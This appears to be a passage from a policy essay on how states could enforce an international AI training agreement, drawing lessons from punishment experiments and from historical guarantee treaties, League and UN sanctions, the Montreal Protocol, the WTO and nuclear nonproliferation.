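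Retaliation has damaged cooperation in experiments where players who share a common project can punish each other directly. Kamei and colleagues cite work by Nikiforakis and by Denant-Boemont and co-authors, which found that cooperation suffers if people can punish only those who have just punished them, but improves if everyone can see how everyone else has punished and can punish in response. When everyone has this information, an uncooperative player can still retaliate, but others can punish that player for it, and they can also punish people who failed to punish uncooperative players.

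This suggests that in an AI agreement, a promise to punish B's violation should come with a promise to respond if B retaliates against C. The evidence is indirect, because the punishers in these games had a stake in the group's success, unlike Fehr and Fischbacher's third parties. Bystanders spend less on punishment than victims do, so retaliation might deter them more easily.

### One decision or several

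Kamei (2017), in *Altruistic Norm Enforcement and Decision-Making Format in a Dilemma*, found that two third parties who each chose their own punishment could make defection unprofitable, while pairs who jointly chose a single punishment did not. Pairs were no more lenient than individuals, but they imposed one punishment instead of two.

An arbiter that replaces several bystanders could therefore weaken enforcement unless it can impose a larger penalty than any one of them would. Publicity might help. *The Role of Visibility on Third Party Punishment Actions for the Enforcement* (Kamei, 2018) reports that a single third party punished much more effectively when a third party in another group learned of their choice. How the punisher is selected may also matter. Kamei and colleagues cite an experiment by Marcin and co-authors in which third parties punished free riders more strongly if the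 group had elected them.

Groups can also keep many punishers and centralize only the decision. In a further experiment with 48 students, Kamei let the ten third parties in each of four groups vote on how much each had to spend on punishment, and applied the median vote. No group punished cooperators, because the few who wanted to were always outvoted. To punish a player who had exploited a cooperator, the groups chose to spend 1, 2, 2 and 5 points per person.

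Even one point each would have taken 30 points from the exploiter, three times the gain from defecting, so three of the groups chose more than they needed. The group that chose 5 imposed a heavier penalty than third parties in York had imposed without a vote. Two groups also voted not to punish when both players defected, so a player who expected the partner to defect still did better by defecting. Voting was more reliable at preventing the punishment of innocent players than at setting an appropriate penalty for guilty ones.

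The vote also made free riding impossible, because the computer charged everyone the agreed amount. A coalition of states has nothing that carries out its votes automatically, so if C lost a vote on sanctions, officials in C would still have to stop the shipment. Evidence from games in which players punish each other directly is also mixed. Kamei and colleagues report that committing to a punishment rule by vote has worked well in repeated games, but may work less well when members differ or meet only once.

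### From students to governments

Governments are groups, and groups might be more selfish or more cautious than their members. In Kamei's 2017 experiment, pairs punished in the same pattern and as strongly as individuals did, and *Teams Do Inflict Costly Third-Party Punishment as Individuals Do* reaches the same conclusion. So having to agree with someone else does not by itself remove the willingness to punish. This is only a weak test of how a cabinet would behave, because two students spending their own small endowment do not have to answer to exporters who would lose their largest customer.

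Punishment was also very cheap. A lone third party in York gave up about 70 pence on average to punish an exploiter, while the average participant earned £8.44 in total. People might refuse to punish if it cost them a month's income, and a country might refuse if it cost several percent of its exports.

The harm third parties can do for each unit they spend matters as much as the stakes. In the experiments, they did 3 points of harm for each point they spent. In the earlier example of a superpower that retaliates, C did only about 0.3 units of harm for each unit it lost. At that rate, the exploiter in York would have lost only about 8.5 points from the 27 that ten third parties spent, less than the 10 it gained. People would probably also spend less if their money had a tenth of the effect, which would reduce the loss further. The experiments are therefore better evidence about disputes in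 which many states face a small violator than about those in which the violator is the United States or China.

Finally, the third parties in these experiments always knew who had defected. If ten governments each punished a state on A's unconfirmed accusation as severely as the students punished a proven defector, the total penalty would be far larger than deterrence required, and the state would probably be innocent.

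## Guarantee treaties and collective security since 1839

The students in these experiments gave up pence to punish a stranger, but governments have sometimes promised to go to war over a violation that did not directly injure them. A few have had to decide whether to keep that promise. Much of the debate then was about whether each guarantor had to act even if the others did nothing.

### Belgium and Luxembourg

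Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830. Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia settled its status in treaties of 1831 and 1839, which made it permanently neutral. In 1867 the British foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, summarized the text in Parliament, saying the articles on Belgium were "thus placed under the guarantee of the Powers" (Hansard). The treaties did not specify whether the powers guaranteed Belgium jointly or individually, or what a guarantor would have to do.

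Stanley was defending a new guarantee for Luxembourg. France had tried to buy the duchy from the Dutch king, Prussia had a garrison in its fortress, and the two countries were close to war. Prussia agreed to withdraw if the powers guaranteed the duchy's neutrality. Stanley's draft committed the powers only to respecting that neutrality. The Prussian ambassador asked for the same guarantee that Belgium had, and the conference considered wording that placed neutrality "under the sanction of the collective (or common) guarantee of the Powers".

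Within weeks of signing the Luxembourg guarantee, British ministers told Parliament that the word "collective" left Britain with almost no obligation to act. The prime minister, the Earl of Derby, held that the Belgian guarantee bound each power separately, while the Luxembourg guarantee bound them only as a group, so that none had to act unless all did. Only France or Prussia was likely to march through the duchy, and both had signed. According to Hansard, Derby said that if either did so, the obligation on the others "would not accrue".

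Derby's best evidence came from two treaties of 1856 on the Ottoman Empire. In the first, seven powers guaranteed its independence "in common". Fifteen days later, Britain, Austria and France guaranteed it again, "jointly and severally", and agreed to treat any breach as a cause for war. Derby argued in a second debate, also recorded in Hansard, that the three would not have needed the later treaty if the earlier one had already bound each of them.

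Derby's critics did not think that Prussia could have meant this. Lord Houghton quoted an Oxford professor of international law, who pointed out that on Derby's reading the guarantors could be called on only when they could not help. A semi-official Prussian newspaper, cited by The Spectator, asked why Prussia would have insisted on a guarantee that worked only against states like Liechtenstein, Greece or Mexico. The Duke of Argyll proposed a middle reading, in which Britain would have to act if the remaining guarantors jointly called on it, so a violator could not release the others from their promise by breaking its own.

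Stanley had hesitated for two or three days before accepting the guarantee. He signed because he was certain that otherwise the conference would collapse and France and Prussia would fight. They went to war three years later, but over a different quarrel. So a promise that the guarantors hardly meant to enforce can still help two rivals back down, though a small state would be unwise to rely on it.

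When the Franco-Prussian War began in 1870, William Gladstone's government supplemented the 1839 guarantee of Belgian neutrality by signing a new treaty with each side. If one side violated Belgium's neutrality, Britain would help the other defend Belgium, but it would not have to join the wider war. According to Hansard, one speaker in the Lords thought it more natural simply to tell both countries that Britain would uphold the existing treaty. But the new treaties specified whom Britain would help and how far it would go. Neither side invaded Belgium, though nobody can tell whether either would have done so without the new treaties.

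British ministers faced the old questions again in 1914. The minister Lewis Harcourt wrote "Is it a joint or several guarantee?" in his notes of the cabinet meeting of 29 July, which Young published in *Lewis Harcourt's Journal of the 1914 War Crisis*. Ministers also wondered whether the treaty bound Britain if other guarantors ignored it, and what to do if Belgium did not ask for help. The last worry was reasonable because, according to Brock (2014) in *Achieving the seemingly impossible*, Belgian ministers suspected that their rescuers might care more about their own safety than about Belgium's.

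On 2 August, Harcourt and David Lloyd George told the prime minister that they spoke for eight to ten colleagues who would not go to war for Belgium. Later that day the group agreed that it would not fight merely because German troops crossed Belgian territory, but that a lasting occupation would threaten a vital British interest. Germany then demanded free passage, Belgium refused, and its king appealed to Britain for diplomatic support. German troops invaded on 4 August, and Britain declared war the same day.

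In his Commons speech (Hansard, 1914), the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, quoted Gladstone's opinion that a guarantee does not bind every party regardless of its circumstances. Rather than claim that the treaty bound Britain automatically, he argued from honor and from the danger of one power dominating the opposite coast. He also expected that Britain, with its powerful fleet, would "suffer but little more" by fighting than by staying out. More than 700,000 British servicemen died. Britain acted partly because it had badly underestimated how much it would lose by fighting, which is *c* in the volunteer's dilemma.

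By then Britain was the only guarantor that still had to decide what to do. Germany had inherited Prussia's promise and broken it, Austria-Hungary was Germany's ally, and France and Russia were already at war with Germany. The case is therefore weak evidence of how several uncommitted guarantors would share the task. The events of 1832, when Belgium invoked the guarantee of 1831, are more informative. Britain and France used force, while Prussia, Russia and Austria declined, although Derby considered each of the five separately bound.

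German troops had entered Luxembourg on 2 August 1914. Grey asked for an examination of the 1867 treaty and concluded that its violation "entailed no obligation upon us to take action" (quoted in The Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War*). Germany thus violated two differently worded treaties within three days, and Britain treated only one of the violations as a reason for war.

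Belgium also had a coast facing England, an army that resisted, and a king who asked for support, so this is not a clean natural experiment. Several ministers had been ready to set aside even the Belgian treaty a few days earlier. The wording probably mattered most as a public argument for a war that the government also wanted for strategic reasons.

The guarantee did not deter Germany. Harcourt recorded a report that people in Berlin expected any British intervention to come too late. Britain had also deliberately kept its intentions vague. Grey told the German ambassador not to assume Britain would stay out, and the French ambassador not to assume it would come in.

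### Locarno and the Rhineland

The Locarno treaty of 1925 closed the gap that Derby had found. In it, Britain, Italy, France, Belgium and Germany "collectively and severally guarantee" Germany's western borders and the demilitarized zone in the Rhineland (English text, HMSO, *Treaty of Mutual Guarantee*, 1926). France, Belgium and Germany promised not to attack one another. Britain and Italy, which had no border at stake, acted as guarantors and were bound to help Germany against a French attack as well as France against a German one.

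An accuser had to take its complaint to the Council of the League of Nations. If the Council found a breach, each signatory had to come to the injured party's help immediately. In flagrant cases, a guarantor had to act without waiting for the Council, once it was satisfied that the breach was unprovoked aggression and that immediate action was necessary. The Council's later recommendations needed the agreement of every member not engaged in the hostilities. A violator that had started a war therefore had no veto, whereas an accused superpower would have one under MIRI's draft.

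The guarantors kept their commitments narrow. *What's the context* (2015), a British government history post, notes that there was no "Eastern Locarno" to protect Poland and Czechoslovakia. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Locarno*, Austen Chamberlain, who negotiated for Britain as foreign secretary, expected those countries to come to terms gradually with Germany over its eastern borders.

On 7 March 1936, Germany sent roughly 20,000 soldiers into the demilitarized Rhineland. Hitler announced the move, so nobody had to detect it or work out who was responsible, and the League Council found a breach twelve days later. Every condition for the promised help had been met, but no guarantor used force.

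France could have acted first. Its army was much larger than the force Germany had sent, but its generals overestimated that force and did not want to move without mobilizing. The caretaker government, with an election approaching, would not give the order. Many people in Britain thought the Germans were only entering their own territory. Italy had no reason to help Britain and France, which were helping to apply League sanctions against it.

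Impartiality had also left Britain unprepared. It could hardly plan a campaign with French generals against Germany while promising to defend Germany against France. Outsiders who guaranteed a US-China agreement would have the same difficulty, since they would need plans for sanctions against both countries and could not fully share them with either. But the Rhineland is weaker evidence about guarantors than it seems, because France, the injured party, did not fight either. A French advance would have made it much harder for Britain to stand aside.

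### The League's sanctions on Italy

The League's members had made a far broader promise than the Locarno guarantors. Under Article 16 of the League's Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its obligations had committed an act of war against all the others, who were to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. In 1921 the members weakened the promise by agreeing that each government would judge for itself whether a breach had occurred, and that members could apply the measures in stages.

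Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League of Nations, on 3 October 1935. The League's Council condemned the invasion four days later, and about fifty governments agreed in the Assembly. Austria, Hungary and Albania, which had close ties to Italy, did not. From 18 November, most members stopped selling arms to Italy, lending to it and buying its goods, and they banned exports to it of materials such as rubber, tin, aluminum and nickel. Switzerland, citing its neutrality, refused to ban imports from Italy.

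The burden was uneven. Yugoslavia had been sending about a fifth of its exports to Italy and lost much of that market. Members had agreed to support those that suffered most, but the trade concessions Yugoslavia received covered only part of its loss. A coalition of middle powers would need a stronger version of this arrangement to survive retaliation against one member.

The list of banned exports did not include oil, coal or steel. The committee that drew up the list included only goods whose supply League members largely controlled, because Italy could have bought the rest from non-members. The United States was the world's largest oil producer and had never joined the League. Italy's trucks, aircraft and ships needed oil above all else in a war far from home. Romania and the Soviet Union, the main suppliers within the League, were willing to stop selling oil if the other suppliers did.

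American law required an arms embargo on both Italy and Ethiopia. The Roosevelt administration also urged companies not to profit from selling oil to either side, but it had no legal power to stop them, and oil shipments to Italy rose. Germany, which had left the League, kept selling coal to Italy. Egypt, another non-member, joined the sanctions. League governments cited American sales as a reason to wait, and the American government did not want to act before the League did. In the threshold model, each government expected the others to stay out, so its best reply was to stay out too.

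In February 1936 a League committee of experts estimated that an oil embargo on Italy would take effect in about three and a half months if all members joined and the United States held its exports to their earlier level. If the United States did not limit its exports, the embargo would only make oil more expensive and harder for Italy to obtain. An embargo imposed in November 1935 could have taken effect by early March, but one imposed when the experts reported would have taken effect only after Ethiopia's capital fell on 5 May.

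Britain and France also held back because they wanted Italy's help against Germany, and because Mussolini let them know he might treat an oil embargo as an act of war. British naval commanders expected to win such a war but feared losing ships they might need against Japan, and doubted that France would help. Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships, as an 1888 convention required.

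In December, the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Italy much of Ethiopia. The plan leaked and Hoare resigned, but the decision on oil was postponed into the new year. Germany's move into the Rhineland made France even less willing to antagonize Italy, and the League lifted the sanctions in July.

Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. The story is weak evidence, since it comes from Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, and doesn't fit the experts' estimate of several months. There is better evidence that states with the power to hurt a violator may be counting on its help in a more important dispute. A chip supplier that depends on the United States for its defense would be in much the same position if the United States broke an AI agreement.

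### The Security Council and its exceptions

The founders of the United Nations tried to correct the League's weakness by giving one body, the Security Council, the power to issue binding orders. Under the UN Charter of 1945, the Council decides whether there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order every member to impose sanctions, and it can authorize force. Members were to make troops available to it under special agreements, but none has concluded one.

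Each of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto these decisions. A party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but can vote on enforcement. The founders accepted this because the great powers would not have joined otherwise, and because coercing one of them could have meant another world war. The Council has created about thirty sanctions programs since 1966, and none has targeted a permanent member.

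When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council over who should hold China's seat, so it could not veto the Council's recommendation that members help the South. Sixteen countries sent combat troops under American command. The United States supplied most of the outside force and lost more than 36,000 people. The Soviet delegate returned in August, and the Council could then do little more about the war.

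Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, as the Cold War was ending, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council wanted to protect Iraq. Within four days the Council imposed a near-total trade embargo that included oil, and Turkey and Saudi Arabia closed the pipelines that carried most of Iraq's exports. In November the Council authorized force by twelve votes to two, with China abstaining, and an American-led coalition drove Iraq out early the next year.

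The United States put the cost of the 1991 Gulf War at about $61 billion, of which other governments paid roughly $54 billion. Such payments are one way to reduce second-order free riding, but someone had to organize them, and most of the money came from Gulf states that feared Iraq and allies that depended on American protection. The United States also cut its aid to Yemen, one of the two Security Council members that had voted against authorizing force. A superpower could use the same methods to stop enforcement.

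In both wars the United States was able and willing to lead, and no veto protected the violator. The wars are good evidence that a large coalition will follow a superpower against a weaker state, but they do not show who would lead if the United States were the violator.

### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union dissolved, although Russia kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads, and in return the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum in Budapest in December 1994. Each promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it.

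The promise of help was much weaker. The three would "seek immediate United Nations Security Council action" if Ukraine suffered aggression or a threat "in which nuclear weapons are used". Otherwise they only had to consult. American negotiators insisted that the English text say "assurances", because they understood "guarantees" to mean the kind of military commitment the United States gives its allies.

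After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, it did not attend the consultations that Ukraine requested. It denied having broken the Budapest Memorandum, arguing in part that a revolution had changed Ukraine's government. After launching its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution against the attack. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine weapons and money and imposed heavy sanctions on Russia, but did not send troops to fight. Their response went well beyond what the memorandum required, though Ukraine could have expected much more under a defense treaty.

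In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine security assurances. Russia was by far the most likely to break them, yet the drafters left the response to the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto. MIRI's Executive Council would likewise let the United States and China veto responses to their own violations. Ukraine also gave up its nuclear weapons before it could test the assurances, so it had little left to withhold when Russia broke them. A middle power that surrendered its chip clusters in return for superpower promises would take a similar risk.

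### Can a group of states replace self-help?

Collective security is the idea that all members of a group will oppose any member that commits aggression. The political scientist John Mearsheimer made the best-known case against it in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). He argued that it requires states to trust one another and put the common interest before their own, but gives them no way to overcome the fear that others will not do the same. A state that comes to a victim's aid may find that no others join it, leaving it weaker in its next conflict.

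He also objected on practical grounds that governments often cannot agree on who the aggressor is, hesitate to punish friends, and argue over how to share the burden. An automatic duty to act, he argued, takes decisions about war away from national parliaments and can turn a local conflict into a general one. The League's treatment of Italy supports much of this, but not the first objection, since nearly every member agreed that Italy was the aggressor.

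Charles and Clifford Kupchan defended a looser arrangement in *Concerts, Collective Security, and the Future of Europe* (1991). In a concert, a few great powers consult regularly and respond together to threats, without promising to act in every case. Their model is the Concert of Europe, which helped prevent war among the great powers from 1815 until the 1850s. In their 1995 reply to Mearsheimer, they argued that states in such a system still balance against an aggressor, as he expects, but coordinate better and can assemble more force. If the system fails, its members can fall back on alliances and are no worse off than before.

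That last claim depends on what members gave up while they trusted the system. A state that has kept its army can return to self-help within weeks, but one that has dismantled its data centers under a treaty may need years to rebuild them, and its rival may use that time to train a model in secret.

The Kupchans also require that the great powers have broadly compatible ideas of an acceptable international order, and that the rest together be able to overpower any one of them. A concert of the United States and China could easily overpower a small country that violated an agreement, but if one of the two were the violator, the outcome would depend mainly on the other. The two sides of the debate disagree less about that kind of dispute than they appear to, because the Kupchans would not expect a concert to work where their conditions fail.

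### What failed, and which case fits AI

The Rhineland zone collapsed because its guarantors were unwilling to act. Better wording would not have saved it, since the text already bound each guarantor separately and the Council had already found a breach. In 1914 Britain eventually chose to defend Belgium, but its army was too small to prevent Germany from occupying most of the country for four years. The oil embargo failed because the League lacked both the means and the will. It could not control American exports, and its leading members avoided finding out whether Washington would follow if they acted first.

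The guarantees to Luxembourg and Ukraine were weakly worded because the guarantors wanted them that way. Derby's government disliked new commitments, and Washington would not offer Ukraine the promise it made to NATO allies. Weak wording is therefore often a sign that guarantors are unwilling to act, and outsiders can see it before anyone tests the promise. Strong wording is a less reliable sign of what guarantors will do, as Locarno showed.

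These cases are famous mostly because something went wrong, so they can make guarantees look less reliable than they are. Guarantees that deter every attack get little attention from historians, and states tend to violate the guarantees they expect others not to honor. Suppose that guarantors would honor each of 80 guarantees with a probability of 90%, and each of another 20 with a probability of 20%. If states violate 5% of the first group and half of the second, there will be 14 violations, and the guarantors will respond to about 40% of them, even though the average probability that they would act is 76% across all 100 guarantees. Statistical studies can correct for part of this bias, which isn't possible with only a handful of well-known crises.

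Luxembourg in 1867 is the case most like a dispute between the United States and China over AI. Two rivals signed the agreement, they were the states most likely to break it, and the other guarantors would not act unless everyone did. If an AI treaty relied on the "collective" action of its members, each member could argue, as Derby did, that it need not act unless all the others did.

Britain's treaties of 1870 suggest a better design. Suppliers such as C could promise both superpowers in advance to cut off whichever one broke the training limit and keep supplying the other. The promise would favor neither side, would not need the violator's consent, and would give the suppliers a powerful partner against the violator. But France and Prussia gave up little by staying out of Belgium, while a superpower might expect to gain far more from a forbidden training run, which is also much easier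 to hide than an invasion.

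## Treaties that penalize violators and non-members through trade and inspection

Guarantors had to be ready to fight, but most modern treaties require less of the states that a breach did not injure. These states may have to stop trading with the violator, take away its vote or refuse to deliver its mail. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, named this practice of denying a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation without using force. They argue that states enforce most international law this way, and that people who think it has no enforcement are considering only enforcement by police.

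Outcasting rules differ in five ways. They may allow or require members to exclude a violator, and they may or may not require a ruling first. Members may withhold the same kind of benefit that the violator denied them or a different kind, and the penalty may or may not have to match the harm. The right to punish may belong only to the injured state or to every member.

Hathaway and Shapiro think treaty designers choose among these options to solve particular problems. If excluding a violator hurts the members who do it, they will do it too rarely unless the treaty requires it. If members want to exclude others anyway, for instance because domestic firms want protection from imports, requiring a ruling first stops them from inventing violations. If the treaty protects something everyone shares, members cannot sensibly respond to a breach by committing the same breach, so they need something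 else to withhold.

The five choices allow 32 combinations, but Hathaway and Shapiro found examples of only eight. Treaties that let uninjured states punish almost always require a ruling first. The exception they found is the treaty on trade in endangered species, under which customs officers turn away any listed animal or plant that lacks the right permit. Officers can check a permit in minutes, so there is little to dispute. C's officials could check a chip license just as easily, but they could not so easily check what B's data center was computing.

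The article shows that outcasting is common, but not that it works. Its main example of success is Libya. In 1992 the UN Security Council ordered all members to impose aviation, arms and diplomatic sanctions until Libya cooperated over the bombing of two airliners. Libya handed over its suspects seven years later. Hathaway and Shapiro credit the breadth of the sanctions, though we can't know from one case what narrower sanctions would have done. They also concede that outcasting favors powerful states, because other states lose more by excluding a member that contributes a lot.

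### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. All countries benefit from cuts made anywhere, so each had a reason to leave them to others. A few countries acting alone might also have achieved little, because factories elsewhere could have expanded and exported to them, a problem economists call leakage.

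The treaty therefore limits what each member consumes as well as what it produces, counting consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It also bans members from trading the chemicals, or products containing them, with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose both suppliers and customers. Negotiators considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, until experts advised that customs officers could not enforce it.

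Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that this threat was credible because the ban reduced leakage, so members had their own reasons to apply it. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough.

The threat also depends on how many countries have joined. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 identical countries, that each would lose 2 on balance by joining, before counting lost trade, and that trade in the restricted goods is worth 0.05 to a country for each partner it has. With 20 members, an outsider loses 1 by staying out and almost 6 by joining, of which almost 4 is trade with the countries still outside. With 90 members, it loses 4.5 by staying out and about 2.5 by joining. Joining becomes the better choice once 70 of the other 99 countries are members.

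This is why Barrett's work on environmental treaties combines trade threats with a minimum level of participation. If the treaty in the example took effect only after 71 countries had ratified it, a country would lose nothing by ratifying early. Once the treaty was in force, no member would gain by leaving and every outsider would gain by joining. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986. It met both requirements in time to take effect in January 1989.

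Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and by 2009 every country in the world had ratified it. The trade threat was only one of the reasons. Ozone loss harmed every country, and in 1990 the members created a fund to pay developing countries' compliance costs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett adds that substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, and that the companies making CFCs were best placed to sell the substitutes.

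There is much less evidence that the treaty works against violators than that it recruits members. Members can suspend a violator's trading rights. When Russia, which was short of money, admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending production, the members restricted its exports of the chemicals and helped to arrange funding to close its factories. Russia stopped production in 2000.

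In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, revealing a hidden violation. Air samples from stations on South Korean and Japanese islands indicated that at least about half of the increase came from eastern China. China's government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. No member imposed trade penalties. Outsiders could detect this breach because the gas drifted across the sea to them, whereas a training run releases nothing that identifies it.

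### A penalty that pays the punisher

Barrett doubted that trade restrictions could enforce a climate treaty as easily. Carbon emissions come from almost everything a country makes, so the restrictions would have to be broad, and such severe threats tend to be less credible. The economist William Nordhaus was more optimistic. His paper *Climate Clubs* (2015) proposed a club whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a small uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

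The tariff's main attraction is that it benefits the countries that impose it. A large importer that taxes foreign goods pushes down the price foreign sellers receive, so it gains as long as the tariff is small. In the volunteer's dilemma, *c* would then be negative, and each member would punish regardless of what the others did. Most sanctions don't benefit the countries that impose them. Nordhaus gives the example of Europe, which raises its own energy prices when it sanctions Russian energy companies.

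He tested the idea with a model of 15 countries and regions that each try to increase their own income. In one calculation, the carbon price is $25 a ton, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow.

| Tariff on non-members | US gain if it joins ($ billion a year) | US gain if it stays out ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 |

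Nordhaus ran the model with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a ton, a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100 a ton, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff because they preferred paying it to cutting emissions so deeply. With mid-range tariffs, a target price of $100 produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a target of $50.

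These results assume that non-members never retaliate, and Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to forbid retaliation. A superpower would be unlikely to comply. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, reported in mid-2026 that China had answered American tariffs and technology restrictions with export controls on critical minerals, and had also used such controls to punish Japan for its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. If non-members retaliate, the tariff may no longer be worth imposing. The G7 countries founded the Climate Club in 2022, but it imposes no penalty tariffs, so nobody has tested Nordhaus's design.

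The model also covers only the decision to join, because it assumes that members always comply. The penalty for staying out is small as well. With a 4% tariff, the United States loses about $16 billion in trade, roughly 0.1% of its output in the year the model uses. A loss of that size may persuade a government to accept a modest carbon price, but it would hardly deter one from staying out of an AI treaty if it expected superintelligence to give it a decisive lead.

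### When only the complainant may retaliate

The World Trade Organization (WTO) does not let states outside a dispute take part in enforcement. If a panel finds that a member has broken the trade rules and the member does not change course, the state that complained may raise its own tariffs against that member, up to a level the WTO approves.

This can be enough when the complainant is large. The United States put tariffs on steel imports in 2002, and the European Union won its case against them. A year before a presidential election, the European Union then prepared tariffs on goods from politically important states, including Florida's citrus fruit. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. By then, the American steel industry had received about twenty months of illegal protection. Barrett suspects that this kind of delay made it worthwhile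 for the United States to break the rules.

Antigua, a Caribbean state that hosted gambling websites, also won a case against the United States. The WTO allowed it to withhold up to $21 million a year in benefits by ignoring American copyrights and patents, but by 2011 it had not done so. Hathaway and Shapiro attribute this to Antigua's reliance on the United States, which supplied 58% of its imports and provided for its security. In 2002 Mexico proposed letting a state in this position sell its right to retaliate, and some of the poorest members asked for collective retaliation. Either idea would have given the winner of a case stronger allies, but the WTO's members adopted neither.

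The steel ruling also depended on a functioning court of appeal. The United States later blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal and leave the case undecided. An AI treaty that requires a ruling before members may punish a violator would have to prevent a superpower from stopping rulings by blocking the appointment of judges.

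Letting the injured state punish the violator still works better than asking the violator to punish itself. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that exceeded its emissions limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus another 30% of it, in the next period. But it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to one. MIRI's Council would face a similar problem if it ordered a superpower to surrender chips. Members could also suspend a Kyoto violator's right to trade emissions permits, but Barrett points out that this would change the price of permits and hurt some countries that had complied. A chip embargo against B might also divide its members, because B's suppliers would lose sales while B's competitors gained.

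### Inspectors who report to others

Under the nuclear non-proliferation regime, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections and governments punish violators. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the IAEA's 35-member board refers serious cases to the UN Security Council. When the IAEA used its own main penalty, suspending technical help, against North Korea in June 1994, the country left the agency within days.

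Referral has been slow. The board first reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993, after inspectors found that its plutonium did not match its declarations. The Council imposed its first broad sanctions in October 2006, after a nuclear test. In Iran's case, an opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, the board reported the country in early 2006, and sanctions followed that December. Diplomacy took up much of that time, including a 1994 deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. Nuclear programs take many years, which leaves time for diplomacy, but an AI training run may take months.

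Suppliers can restrict nuclear sales without waiting for the Security Council. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them. Since 1992 its members have promised not to sell reactors or fuel to any state, other than the five that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, unless that state places all its nuclear activities under IAEA inspection. An exporter therefore only has to check whether the buyer accepts inspection.

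The group has no treaty and no penalties for its members, and it decides by consensus. In 2008 the United States persuaded it to exempt India from its export rules, although India has never joined the NPT. China has built reactors in Pakistan, which has also never joined the NPT, and justifies this by an agreement that predates China's membership of the group. Pakistan was not a member of the group, and a network run by one of its scientists, A. Q. Khan, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

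The consensus rule has since become a bigger obstacle. SIPRI reported in 2026 that Russia was blocking additions to the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and two similar groups, one for missiles and one for conventional arms. Members still met to discuss new technologies, including semiconductors, and some then adopted the controls nationally. So a blocked group can still help willing suppliers coordinate, though the others remain free to sell. The United States, once a leading member, reportedly restricted its staff's travel to meetings of the conventional-arms group in March 2025.

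### North Korea: monitoring after a veto

Between 2006 and 2017 the Security Council unanimously passed several resolutions against North Korea. They banned most of its exports, including coal and textiles, and capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. A panel of eight experts, with Russian and Chinese members, investigated breaches and published its findings. North Korea carried out six nuclear tests over the same period. Most of its trade is with China, which fears a collapse on its border, so the sanctions' effect depended on how strictly China was willing to enforce them.

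By early 2024 Russia was firing North Korean shells and missiles at Ukraine, in breach of sanctions it had voted for. On 28 March it vetoed the renewal of the mandate of the UN panel monitoring those sanctions. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for renewal, and China abstained. Russia had wanted a time limit on the sanctions. The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions stayed in force because lifting them takes a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

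In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, France and Germany, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over the panel's work. Its first report, in May 2025, described North Korea sending arms and troops to Russia, and Russia sending North Korea more oil than the UN limit allows. A second, in October 2025, covered North Korean hacking and cryptocurrency theft. Russia cannot veto the team or edit its findings. But the team consists of the United States and its allies and has no UN mandate, so governments that distrust Washington can dismiss its reports more easily than the panel's.

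States that are willing to monitor can therefore replace a monitoring body within months, even against a permanent member's wishes, but they cannot replace punishment so easily. Russia could also veto any attempt to revive the panel, and it now judges sanctions that it is among the states accused of breaking. An AI agency would be in a weaker position after a similar veto, because the ship tracking, intelligence and intercepted cargo that the monitoring team relies on would reveal much less about a training run inside a data center.

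### Iran: sanctions that return unless the Council objects

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal prevented permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their vetoes to block the return of sanctions. Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment, and the Council lifted its sanctions. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Under this mechanism, which diplomats called snapback, Russia and China could not have kept the sanctions lifted without the consent of the other permanent members.

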